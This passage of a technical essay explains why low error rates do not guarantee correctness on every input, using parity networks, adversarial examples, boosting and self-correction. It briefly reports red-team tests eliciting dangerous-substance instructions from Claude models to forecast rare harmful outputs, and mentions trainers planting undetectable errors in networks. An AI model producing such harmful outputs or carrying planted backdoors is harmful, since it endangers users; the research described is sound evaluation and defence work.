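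They also trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using labels for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. For the remaining strings, the networks predicted labels that made the function less sensitive than the true one. This fits Thornton's result that an older kind of network tended to give a parity pattern missing from training the label of its neighbours.

### Writing down the running parity

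Instead of giving the answer in one go, a transformer can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step is the XOR of the previous answer and the next bit. For 10110:

| next bit | previous parity | new parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A transformer can write the running parity after each bit, so that the last entry is the answer. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit, so its sensitivity is 2 for a string of any length. Hahn and Rofin proved that each step's sensitivity is also bounded for any other task that a finite-state machine can do by reading the input once. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, the solution stayed robust to small weight changes even at about 300 bits.

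The number of steps now grows with the string, which gets around the limits of a fixed number of layers. But one wrong step reverses every later answer until another error cancels it. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the final answer is right about 91% of the time for 100 bits but 57% for 1,000.

### Training on the intermediate answers

Intermediate answers help even more with hidden-subset parity, where training has to find the relevant bits. Wies and colleagues (2023) showed that recurrent networks can learn this task in polynomially many steps if the loss also includes the intermediate answers. During training, the network received the correct earlier answers as input instead of its own, a method called teacher forcing. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) builds on this result.

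Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer with one attention head. They assume that k is a power of 2. The transformer splits the relevant bits into pairs and computes the parity of each pair, then combines these parities in pairs until only one, the label, is left. For k = 32, it generates 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 parities, one at a time, and can use earlier ones as inputs.

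For each answer, the attention head has to find the two correct inputs. If bits are written as +1 or −1, the average of the two is +1 or −1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. A fixed function then maps +1 and −1 to +1, and 0 to −1, which gives the parity of the pair. The head therefore only has to learn which inputs to attend to.

At the start, the head gives equal weight to all available positions. The product of the correct intermediate answer and its two true inputs is always +1, while the product with any other pair averages about zero. The gradient step therefore shifts weight towards the two correct positions. Kim and Suzuki proved that, for large enough n, a single large gradient step is enough to learn any such parity with teacher forcing and slightly more than n² examples.

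The intermediate answers help by splitting one huge search into small ones. With n = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of k bits, but only 2,016 pairs of input bits. Without the intermediate answers, the bounds on gradient information apply again.

Only someone who already knows the subset can calculate the intermediate answers needed for this supervision. The labels therefore contain much of the solution, as does the function that computes the parity of a pair. Full parity does not have this problem, because anyone can calculate the running parities of a string.

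Kim and Suzuki also proved a version without teacher forcing, in which the transformer has to use its own intermediate answers. Early mistakes would normally make the later answers that depend on them wrong. To prevent this, Kim and Suzuki add unlabelled random strings to detect which levels of the calculation are still untrained, and a filter sets the outputs that depend on those levels to zero. Each level can use only earlier levels, and the weights are rounded to whole numbers after each update. Training then takes log₂ k steps, one for each level, or five for k = 32.

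In their experiments, they used small learning rates and many passes through 100,000 strings of 64 bits, without the rounding. The results for k = 32 were:

| training signal | result |
|---|---|
| final answer only | no progress |
| intermediate answers, using the network's own outputs | some intermediate answers improved, but the final answer did not |
| intermediate answers with teacher forcing | learned the parity |
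| intermediate answers with the filter | learned the parity |

A transformer with more layers also failed when it received only the final answers. The network in the second row had intermediate labels but still failed because errors at the lower levels accumulated.

### Noisy labels and more data

Transformers are worse than simpler networks at some parity tasks, but not all. In October 2026, Paren compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons, the ReLU networks discussed earlier, on hidden-subset parities where 60% to 100% of the training labels were correct. The transformers lost less accuracy as the noise increased, while the perceptrons often memorised the wrong labels. With clean labels, the perceptrons coped better with longer strings. More training data made both differences larger.

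More data also slowed the transformers down. With 10,000 training steps, they did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. Paren then increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, so that each example appeared about 320 times. The longest parity that the transformers could learn rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. At 22 bits, neither of these runs succeeded:

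| examples | training steps | accuracy on training set | accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 30,000 | 90.4% | 59.7% |
| 240,000 | 300,000 | 77.1% | 70.2% |

The larger set led to a better rule but a worse fit, even with ten times as many steps. Paren suspects that varied data makes the gradient noisier, which slows the search for the relevant bits, but did not test this. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps, then on all of it, worked better than switching earlier.

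In another experiment, the label matched one parity perfectly and five easier ones 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both perceptrons and transformers fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they usually failed to use the parity that always matched when it involved strings of 10 bits or more. Fresh examples helped the perceptrons but often made the transformers worse.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and different methods to limit overfitting. The difficulties Paren's networks had with 22 bits do not contradict Hahn and Rofin's successes at 25, because Paren's networks had to learn which half of the bits to count.

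### What language models can do

A language model can answer immediately, write out its reasoning first, or run a program. These give very different results on parity.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion weights, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, it got 49.6% of the parity questions right, no better than guessing. With reasoning, it got 76.5%, compared with 97.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Its reasoning on parity averaged more than 10,000 characters. The test counted any response of more than 32,768 tokens as wrong, so the model may have run out of space on some of the questions it got wrong.

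A 7-billion-weight model trained on the test's tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, scored 98.3%. Its reasoning averaged about 1,700 characters and followed a more predictable pattern. A model of this size can therefore carry out the steps with few errors, and Qwen3-8B's lower score does not reflect a general limit on written reasoning.

Larger models can still make mistakes on very short strings. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on every binary string in order of length, without tools. It was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits, but answered 1 instead of 0 for the five-bit string 11000. This error shows the model was not reliable at five bits, but not how often it was wrong. If 11000 had been its only error, it would have scored 97% on the 32 five-bit strings.

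The result also depends on the wording of the question. In Sato's multiplication tests on the Qwen2.5 models, rewording the prompt often changed the smallest problem size that a model got wrong. Written reasoning did not prevent errors on some simple tasks. In January 2026, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

Sato excluded tools to measure the model itself. Sato notes that a model with a calculator might have no upper limit on multiplication, although it could still skip the calculator or misread the result. Parity is even easier to hand over to a program, which only has to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. GPT-5.2 could already write much more complex code, such as fluid dynamics simulations.

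Language models that can run code can compute the parity of strings far longer than any network in these experiments has learned, if they copy the string correctly and use the program. With written reasoning alone, a model can solve parity by updating one bit at a time, but its accuracy depends on how reliably it carries out each step. Models are least reliable when they answer immediately, without reasoning or code. Qwen3-8B was at chance, and GPT-5.2 made an error on a five-bit string.

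## What does a low error rate guarantee about every input?

A low error rate limits how many inputs a network gets wrong, but not which ones. It guarantees a correct answer on every input only if something else about the network, such as its design, rules out rare errors.

### When m tests show no errors

If a network's true error rate is p, the chance that m independent random tests find no errors is (1 − p)ᵐ, or about e^(−pm). At p = 3/m, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. If the error rate were above 3/m, the tests would therefore find an error at least 95% of the time. So when m tests find no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/m.

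| tests without an error | error rate is below | 20-bit strings that could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 314 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3.1 million | 0.0001% | 0 |

Ruling out a single misclassified 20-bit string with about 95% confidence takes roughly three times as many random tests as there are strings, because random tests repeat some strings and miss others. After 1,048,576 random tests, as many as there are strings, about 37% of the strings remain untested. Testing each string once takes the same number of tests and finds any error.

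With 30 bits, a network could pass the test of 8,192 inputs that Barak and colleagues used and still misclassify about 393,000 strings. With 100 bits, ruling out even one wrong string would take 3.8 × 10³⁰ random tests, or about 10¹⁴ years at a billion tests per second.

A higher confidence level requires more tests for the same bound. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found language models that made no errors in a million tests on some types of maths question. Using a two-sided 99% interval, they put the error rate below 5.3/m, or 0.00053%. Measuring a rate that isn't zero takes even more tests. By their calculation, measuring an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that takes about ten million.

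### When a few tests are enough

The bound holds for any network. If we know something about the function the network computes, a few tests can be enough, because some functions can't be wrong on only a few inputs.

| what we know about the network's answers | smallest error rate above zero | clean random tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| they are the parity of some subset | 1/2 | 5 |
| they depend only on the four bits that decide the correct answer | 1/16 | 47 |
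| nothing, for 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 3.1 million |

The product unit that Larue and colleagues trained belongs in the first row, because with a cut-off at 1/2 it always computes some parity. If it classifies five uniformly random strings correctly, we can therefore be 95% confident that it is right on every input, even when inputs have 100,000 bits. An ordinary ReLU network can be wrong on only one string, so it belongs in the last row unless someone examines its weights.

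Choosing which inputs to test can help as much as knowing the function. A 20-bit counting network's output depends only on the number of 1s in the input, so testing 21 strings, one for each number of 1s from 0 to 20, checks it completely.

### When use differs from the tests

The 3/m bound holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Take the 20-bit counting network without its last unit, which is wrong only when all 20 bits are 1. Its error rate depends heavily on how common 1s are:

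| chance that each bit is 1 | inputs that the network gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

If no input is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the error rate in use is at most r times the error rate in the tests. If the tests use uniform strings and each bit in use is 1 with probability 90%, r is about 127,000. A million tests without an error would guarantee only that the error rate in use is below 38%. The same problem appeared in the networks Cornacchia and Mossel trained, which fitted strings with few −1s perfectly but made many errors on uniform strings.

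Rare errors in language models also depend on the mix of inputs. Kim and colleagues took nine word problems from GSM8K and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three fairly small models and took the majority vote of several answers to each question. Most of the failures on a given problem often came from a single value:

- For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. In one example it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
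- For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on another problem came when the water figure in a ratio of sugar to water was 1, as in 15 teaspoons of sugar to 1 cup of water. The model brought in an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons.
- For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on a third problem involved the number 35.

If a value appears in one question out of 20 but accounts for 82% of the failures, questions with that value fail about 16 times as often as the average. Users who often need that value will find the model much less reliable than the tests suggest. Asking again doesn't help much. Majority voting removed the random slips, so the remaining failures were even more concentrated on a few inputs.

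### A billion uses

Repeated use turns a small error rate into a large number of errors. For a billion independent uses:

| error rate | expected errors | chance of at least one | clean tests needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | almost 100% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 20 billion | 0.05 | 5% | 60 billion |

So to be reasonably sure of a billion uses without an error, you would first need about 60 billion error-free tests. The US aviation regulator has a similar target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). To show this by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years without such an error.

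A network that misclassifies a single 20-bit string would make about 950 errors on a billion random inputs. If the inputs were 100 bits long, a network with one misclassified string would be effectively perfect for users with random inputs, because the chance of that string coming up even once in a billion uses is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

### When someone searches for the error

The rarity of errors offers much less protection against someone searching for them. Someone who knows that the damaged 20-bit network counts 1s can find its one error in at most 21 attempts. The same approach takes at most 101 attempts for a damaged 100-bit network.

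A search can also select errors that nobody was looking for. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, warns that a function can be right almost all the time on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search. Suppose a program rates options with an error rate of one in a million, and each error gives top marks to a bad option. If only one option in ten million deserves top marks, then among 100 million options, about 100 bad ones and 10 good ones get them. A user who picks one of these at random gets a bad option about 91% of the time.

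### How parity differs from ordinary tasks

Parity makes it easy to study rare errors because anyone can work out the right answer for every input. Most tests of language models lack this advantage. In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues found that wrong labels are common in standard tests and hide the models' remaining failures. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores about 99%, and a model that makes real mistakes might get the same score.

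In other ways, parity is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. Flipping any bit of a string reverses its parity, but changing a few pixels of a photograph almost never changes what it shows. A network that treats similar photographs alike will therefore get many unfamiliar ones right. Treating similar strings alike produces errors on parity, as it did when Thornton left out one of the 16 four-bit patterns.

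Natural inputs also have structure, and photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Uniformly random bits have no such structure, so a learner has no familiar cases to rely on. Image classifiers with low error rates still turned out to misclassify inputs very close to ones they classified correctly, even though both differences suggest that a low error rate should mean more for photographs than for parity.

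### Rare errors close to almost every input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs might be so rare that a random test almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test input. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers, some of which lie arbitrarily close to any real number even though a random real number is almost never rational.

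*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones but is wrong on every rational number. It classifies virtually every randomly chosen number correctly, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each one. The paper criticizes this analogy for adversarial examples because it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange function.

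Even in a finite set of inputs, errors can be rare and still lie close to a typical input if the inputs have many dimensions. About 2 × 10¹³ strings lie within ten flips of any given 100-bit string. If one string in a trillion were misclassified, at random, a typical string would have about 19 misclassified strings within ten flips. Short strings have too few neighbours for this. For every 20-bit string to be misclassified or have a misclassified neighbour one flip away, at least one string in 21 would have to be misclassified.

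In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for such errors in trained networks. The inputs were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to decide which sphere each point was on. As with parity, a simple rule gives the right answer for every input. Here, the rule is to measure the point's distance from the centre.

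Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, so by the 3/m rule its error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million. They then searched for errors by starting from random points and moving each one in small steps that raised the loss. After every step they returned the point to its sphere so that the right answer stayed the same.

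On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though there may have been some.

Geometry explains part of this. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way we choose the poles. To keep errors as far as possible from most points, we would gather them in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error, which holds for any classifier. In 500 dimensions it is approximately:

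| error rate on the inner sphere | largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

They measured several kinds of network during training, and the distances were always close to this limit. For the distance to double from 0.1 to 0.2, the error rate has to fall from 1% to a few in a million.

The limit doesn't explain why natural images have adversarial examples. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of inputs that made up 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the other images. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than geometry required.

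### Wrong weights that average out

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that shows how rare errors arise on the spheres. After a suitable rotation of the input to coordinates z₁, z₂, …, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and places the point on the outer sphere if the total is above 1. The network is right everywhere exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

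On a random point, each zᵢ² is a small share of the total, so the weighted sum Σαᵢzᵢ² depends mostly on the average of the α's. If that average is about 0.8 and the α's don't vary too much, the network classifies almost every random point correctly. But for a point on the inner sphere that lies along axis i, the weighted sum is αᵢ, so the network misclassifies the point if αᵢ is above 1.

After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 20 million random points, but at least 325 of its 500 α's were outside the correct range. When training used new examples throughout, 50 million in all, every α ended up inside the range and the network made no errors at all.

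Another run started from weights that made no errors. Further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and training increased that confidence while making the network less accurate on rare points.

As with parity, a learner that makes the right assumption does much better. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes how to calculate a single useful feature from the distances between data points. A simple classifier that uses this feature is almost perfect on the spheres, even when an adversary changes the inputs.

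### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A clean test shows only that the error rate is below 3/m. A test of a language model can sometimes reveal more, because the model usually generates words at random according to probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer 9,999 times and a bad one once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that a small test hadn't yet produced. For each question, they measured the probability that the language model gives a particular kind of bad answer, then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. They modeled the logarithm of the largest probability as shrinking in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten.

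For example, suppose that the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2% (an exponent of about 2.7), and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% (an exponent of about 1.8).

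Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten largest probabilities in each test. The questions were designed to get several Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average miss was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

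They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in many uses, which can be high even when no question is especially risky. If each of 500,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they assumed that the questions in use resemble those in the test. They also depend on accurate probabilities for individual questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a sampling method for estimating them and suggests using the results as inputs to these forecasts.

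The method would not work in the same way for the parity networks described so far. They always give the same answer to the same string, so each string has an error probability of either 0 or 1. If a test finds no errors, all the measured probabilities are 0 and there is no trend to extend. One could try to forecast errors from how close the outputs come to the cut-off, but this would fail for the missing-unit network with its original weights. Its output is exactly right on every string except the one it gets wrong, so a test that leaves out that string gives no sign of the error.

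### Humanity's First Exam

Current models still make occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked the models each question several times.

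The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five answered correctly at least once in every group, so they did not completely lack the ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam.

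Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also doesn't measure the error rate on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. And the exam is too small to detect very rare errors. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would only show that the error rate is below about 0.6%.

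### Do rare errors shrink or persist?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better training would remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but break the learned function, and thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that getting every slightly altered image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right. He thought training on adversarial examples would probably work with enough of both.

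Several results support the view that rare errors become rarer with larger networks and more data. On the spheres, the simpler network had hundreds of wrong α's after training on a million examples and none after 50 million. In 2,000 dimensions, a network with half the hidden units needed for a perfect solution still reached estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on one sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the other, which fits Christiano's guess that being right everywhere takes a larger network than being right almost everywhere.

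Language models have improved as well. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" on the exam over six months. Part of that progress may come from the researchers choosing questions that earlier models had failed.

Other results support the view that training on the average loss need not remove rare errors. The ReLU network on the spheres still had errors after 50 million examples, when its loss on new points was below one billionth. The run that started without errors developed some while its average loss was falling.

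Rabanser and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence. They tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and found that ability improved greatly over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly. However, their reliability measures are separate from the error rate. For instance, an agent that fails the same task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it.

The two views are compatible, because an error rate can keep falling without reaching zero. With 20 bits, training can include every string, so the last misclassified one still contributes to the loss. With 100 bits, a billion batches of a billion random strings would almost certainly never include the last misclassified string. Training can then correct it only as a side effect of learning from other strings, for example by finding a rule that covers them all.

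## Can the remaining wrong inputs be found and corrected?

The best way to deal with rare errors depends on what we already know. If the wrong inputs are in the training data, boosting can correct them. If the correct function obeys a known algebraic rule, as parity does, we can correct the network's answer on any input with a few extra runs. For most tasks we know neither the wrong inputs nor such a rule, so we have to search for errors, estimate how likely they are, or try to prove that there are none.

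### Giving wrong examples more weight

Boosting trains a series of simple rules, each on data reweighted towards the examples that earlier rules got wrong. The best-known version, AdaBoost, works like this:

1. Give all training examples equal weight.
2. Find a simple rule that is right on more than half of the examples, measured by weight.
3. Change the weights so that the examples this rule got wrong carry half of the total, and those it got right carry the other half.
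4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then let the rules vote, with more accurate rules counting for more.

Suppose a rule is right on 1,023 of 1,024 equally weighted examples. Step 3 raises the weight of the one wrong example from 0.1% of the total to 50%. The next rule can then beat chance only if it gets that example right.

If every rule is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the weight, then after T rounds the vote is wrong on at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples. *Advances in Boosting (Invited Talk)* (2013) proves this using a penalty that is at least 1 for every example the vote gets wrong. Each round multiplies the average penalty by at most √(1 − 4γ²), which is never more than exp(−2γ²).

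With γ = 0.1, each rule only has to be right 60% of the time. After 347 rounds the bound on the error rate falls below 1/1,024, which means no errors on a training set of 1,024 examples.

Parity breaks the condition that every rule beats chance. If all possible inputs have equal weight, any rule that ignores one of the relevant bits is right exactly half the time. Then γ = 0, the bound is 1, and AdaBoost can't get past the first round. In a random sample of 1,024 examples, the rate at which a single bit agrees with the label typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. A rule can exploit that coincidence on the sample, but the coincidence won't help on other inputs.

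Boosting can learn full parity if its rules count 1s, though choosing such rules requires already knowing that the count determines parity. The rules are "at least j of the bits are 1" for each j, their opposites, and the two constant answers. For ten bits, the counting network shows that the correct label, written as +1 or −1, is a sum of eleven such rules. The label's correlation with itself is 1 under any weighting of the examples, so its correlations with the eleven rules must add up to 1. At least one correlation is therefore 1/11 or more, so that rule beats chance by at least 1/22. After 1,678 rounds on all 1,024 inputs, the vote classifies every one correctly.

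AdaBoost's guarantee covers only the training set. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) proves that, with m training examples, its error on new inputs can be as large as a constant times

d ln(mγ²/d) / (mγ²),

plus a term that depends on the confidence required. Here d is the VC dimension of the simple rules, the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For d = 10, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the formula gives about 0.7% before the constant. AdaBoost also treats a mislabelled example like any other error, so it will work just as hard to fit a wrong label.

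### Correcting one answer with two others

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to correct a program that is right on most inputs, without having to find the ones it gets wrong. Their method suits parity particularly well.

Let x XOR r be the string with a 1 wherever x and r differ, so that 1100 XOR 1010 = 0110. For any parity f,

f(x) = f(r) XOR f(x XOR r).

This holds because each relevant bit of r appears in both terms on the right and cancels, leaving the relevant bits of x. To find the parity of x, we can therefore draw a random string r, run the network on r and on x XOR r, and combine the two answers with XOR.

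Suppose the network is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs.

- The string r is uniformly random, so the network is wrong on it with probability ε.
- For a fixed x, every string equals x XOR r for exactly one r. So x XOR r is also uniformly random, and the network is wrong on it with probability ε.
- The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2ε. If both are right, so is the result.

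The argument never uses the network's answer on x, so the bound holds for every x, including the ones the network gets wrong. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives the same proof for functions that depend on one bit.

The four-bit counting network without h₄ is wrong only on 1111. If r = 0110, then 1111 XOR 0110 = 1001. The network correctly answers 0 on both 0110 and 1001, and 0 XOR 0 = 0, the right answer for 1111. The result is wrong only when r is 0000 or 1111, because one of the two strings is then 1111. Those are 2 of the 16 choices of r, or a fraction of 2ε.

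Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority makes errors much rarer. With 11 tries, the majority is wrong only if at least six tries fail:

| network's error rate | each try errs at most | majority of 11 tries errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3 in 100 million |
| 5% | 10% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |

The networks that Kou and colleagues trained on 20-bit strings had an average error rate of 3.1%. At that error rate, 11 tries would reduce the chance of a wrong answer to about 2 in 100,000 on every input.

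We can reuse the same random strings for all inputs. With ε = 1% and 20 bits, the chance of error on one input multiplied by the number of inputs is less than 3%. So if we draw 11 strings once and keep them, there is at least a 97% chance that the corrected network is right on all 1,048,576 inputs. For 100 bits, 59 strings are enough for a chance above 99%, although 10³⁰ inputs are too many to test. Each corrected answer then takes 118 runs of the network.

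The method also corrects a network that always gives the opposite of the parity, because both answers in each try are wrong and the two errors cancel.

### Testing for parity without labels

Self-correction assumes that the network is close to a parity. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test can check this without any correct labels. It draws two random strings x and y and checks whether

N(x) XOR N(y) = N(x XOR y),

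where N is the network's answer. An exact parity always passes. As *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains, the harder part is to show that only functions close to a parity pass with high probability.

The proof can use the correlations described earlier. If we write the answers as +1 and −1, the test passes when the product N(x)N(y)N(x XOR y) is +1. We can then write N as a weighted sum of parities and multiply out, which shows that the average of this product is the sum of the cubes of N's correlations with all the parities. The squares of the correlations add up to 1, so the cubes add up to at most the largest correlation. If the network differs from its nearest parity on a fraction ε of inputs, the largest correlation is 1 − 2ε. The test therefore passes with probability at most 1 − ε.

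If 300 tests, which take 900 runs of the network, produce no failures, the 3/m rule gives 95% confidence that the network differs from some parity on less than 1% of inputs. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that if at most a small fraction ε of tests fail, then for every input x, at least about 1 − 4ε of the random strings r give the same corrected answer.

A network that computes the parity of the wrong subset of bits also passes the linearity test, so passing doesn't show that the network learned the right parity. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a few correctly labelled examples will almost certainly reveal the mistake. We can also find the subset by running the corrected network on each string that contains a single 1. The output is 1 exactly when the position of that 1 belongs to the subset.

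*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the same division of labour in program testing. A self-tester rejects programs that are wrong too often, and a self-corrector corrects the rare errors in programs that pass.

### Why most tasks can't use self-correction

Other functions besides parity also have a useful rule. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo a fixed number but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we can draw a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, so that u cancels. Each try uses the program three times, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many tries is almost certainly right.

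Goldwasser and colleagues extend self-correction to machine learning models. Their methods work when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function that correlates strongly with a few parities, such as a shallow decision tree. These are assumptions about the task, so they can hold even if someone has tampered with the network. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant errors that no feasible test would detect. Self-correction can still remove such errors without detecting them.

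Most tasks have no such rule. To correct a photograph's label this way, we would need other inputs that each look like an ordinary random photograph and whose labels together determine the right answer. XORing two photographs pixel by pixel produces something close to noise, and its label, if it has one, gives no information about either photograph.

Randomised smoothing needs less structure. It makes many small random changes to an input and takes the network's majority answer. This works if the network is right on most nearby inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the network wrong on a whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Smoothing is also useless for parity, because flipping one relevant bit changes the correct answer.

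### Searching for errors and training on them

Adversarial training searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. This can correct an error much faster than waiting for the input to turn up at random.

Ordinary training takes about 1.45 million steps to repair the 20-bit counting network whose last hidden unit has an output weight of zero. Adding the all-ones input to every batch of 32 other inputs raises its share of the data from about one in a million to 1/33, and the repair then takes about 46 steps.

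Searching for wrong inputs and training on them corrects only the errors that the search finds. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. They also mention methods that search over the network's internal activity instead of its inputs, which can help when an input that causes an error is hard to find.

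A failed search is weak evidence that there are no errors. On the spheres, for instance, a search found errors in a network that had passed 20 million random tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results on a set of 60 problems, some of which contain wrong inputs that the designers deliberately made hard for gradient-based search to find. The most successful tool found wrong inputs in 45 of the 60, while two others found none. Several tools reported proofs that 14 of the problems had no wrong inputs.

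### Estimating errors too rare to sample

Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely an error is even if random testing would almost never produce it. One approach, importance sampling, tests the network on inputs that are more likely to cause the error, then corrects the estimate for this change in sampling.

For example, the 20-bit counting network without its last unit is wrong only on the all-ones input, which is about one random input in a million. If we make each bit 1 with probability 90%, that input appears in about 12% of the tests. We count each appearance as about 0.0000078 of an error, which is the input's probability under ordinary random testing divided by its probability in these tests. A thousand tests then give the true error rate to within about 9%. Ordinary random testing would need more than 100 million tests to be that precise.

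The difficulty is knowing which inputs to favour. If we had made 0s more common, we would probably have found no errors and estimated the error rate as zero.

Wu and Hilton tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model's first choice for the next word or word fragment would be a particular target. The targets' true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find these values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs.

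They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling.** One method used gradients to choose likely words for each position separately. Another took a random walk through whole inputs and so could find combinations of words that mattered together.
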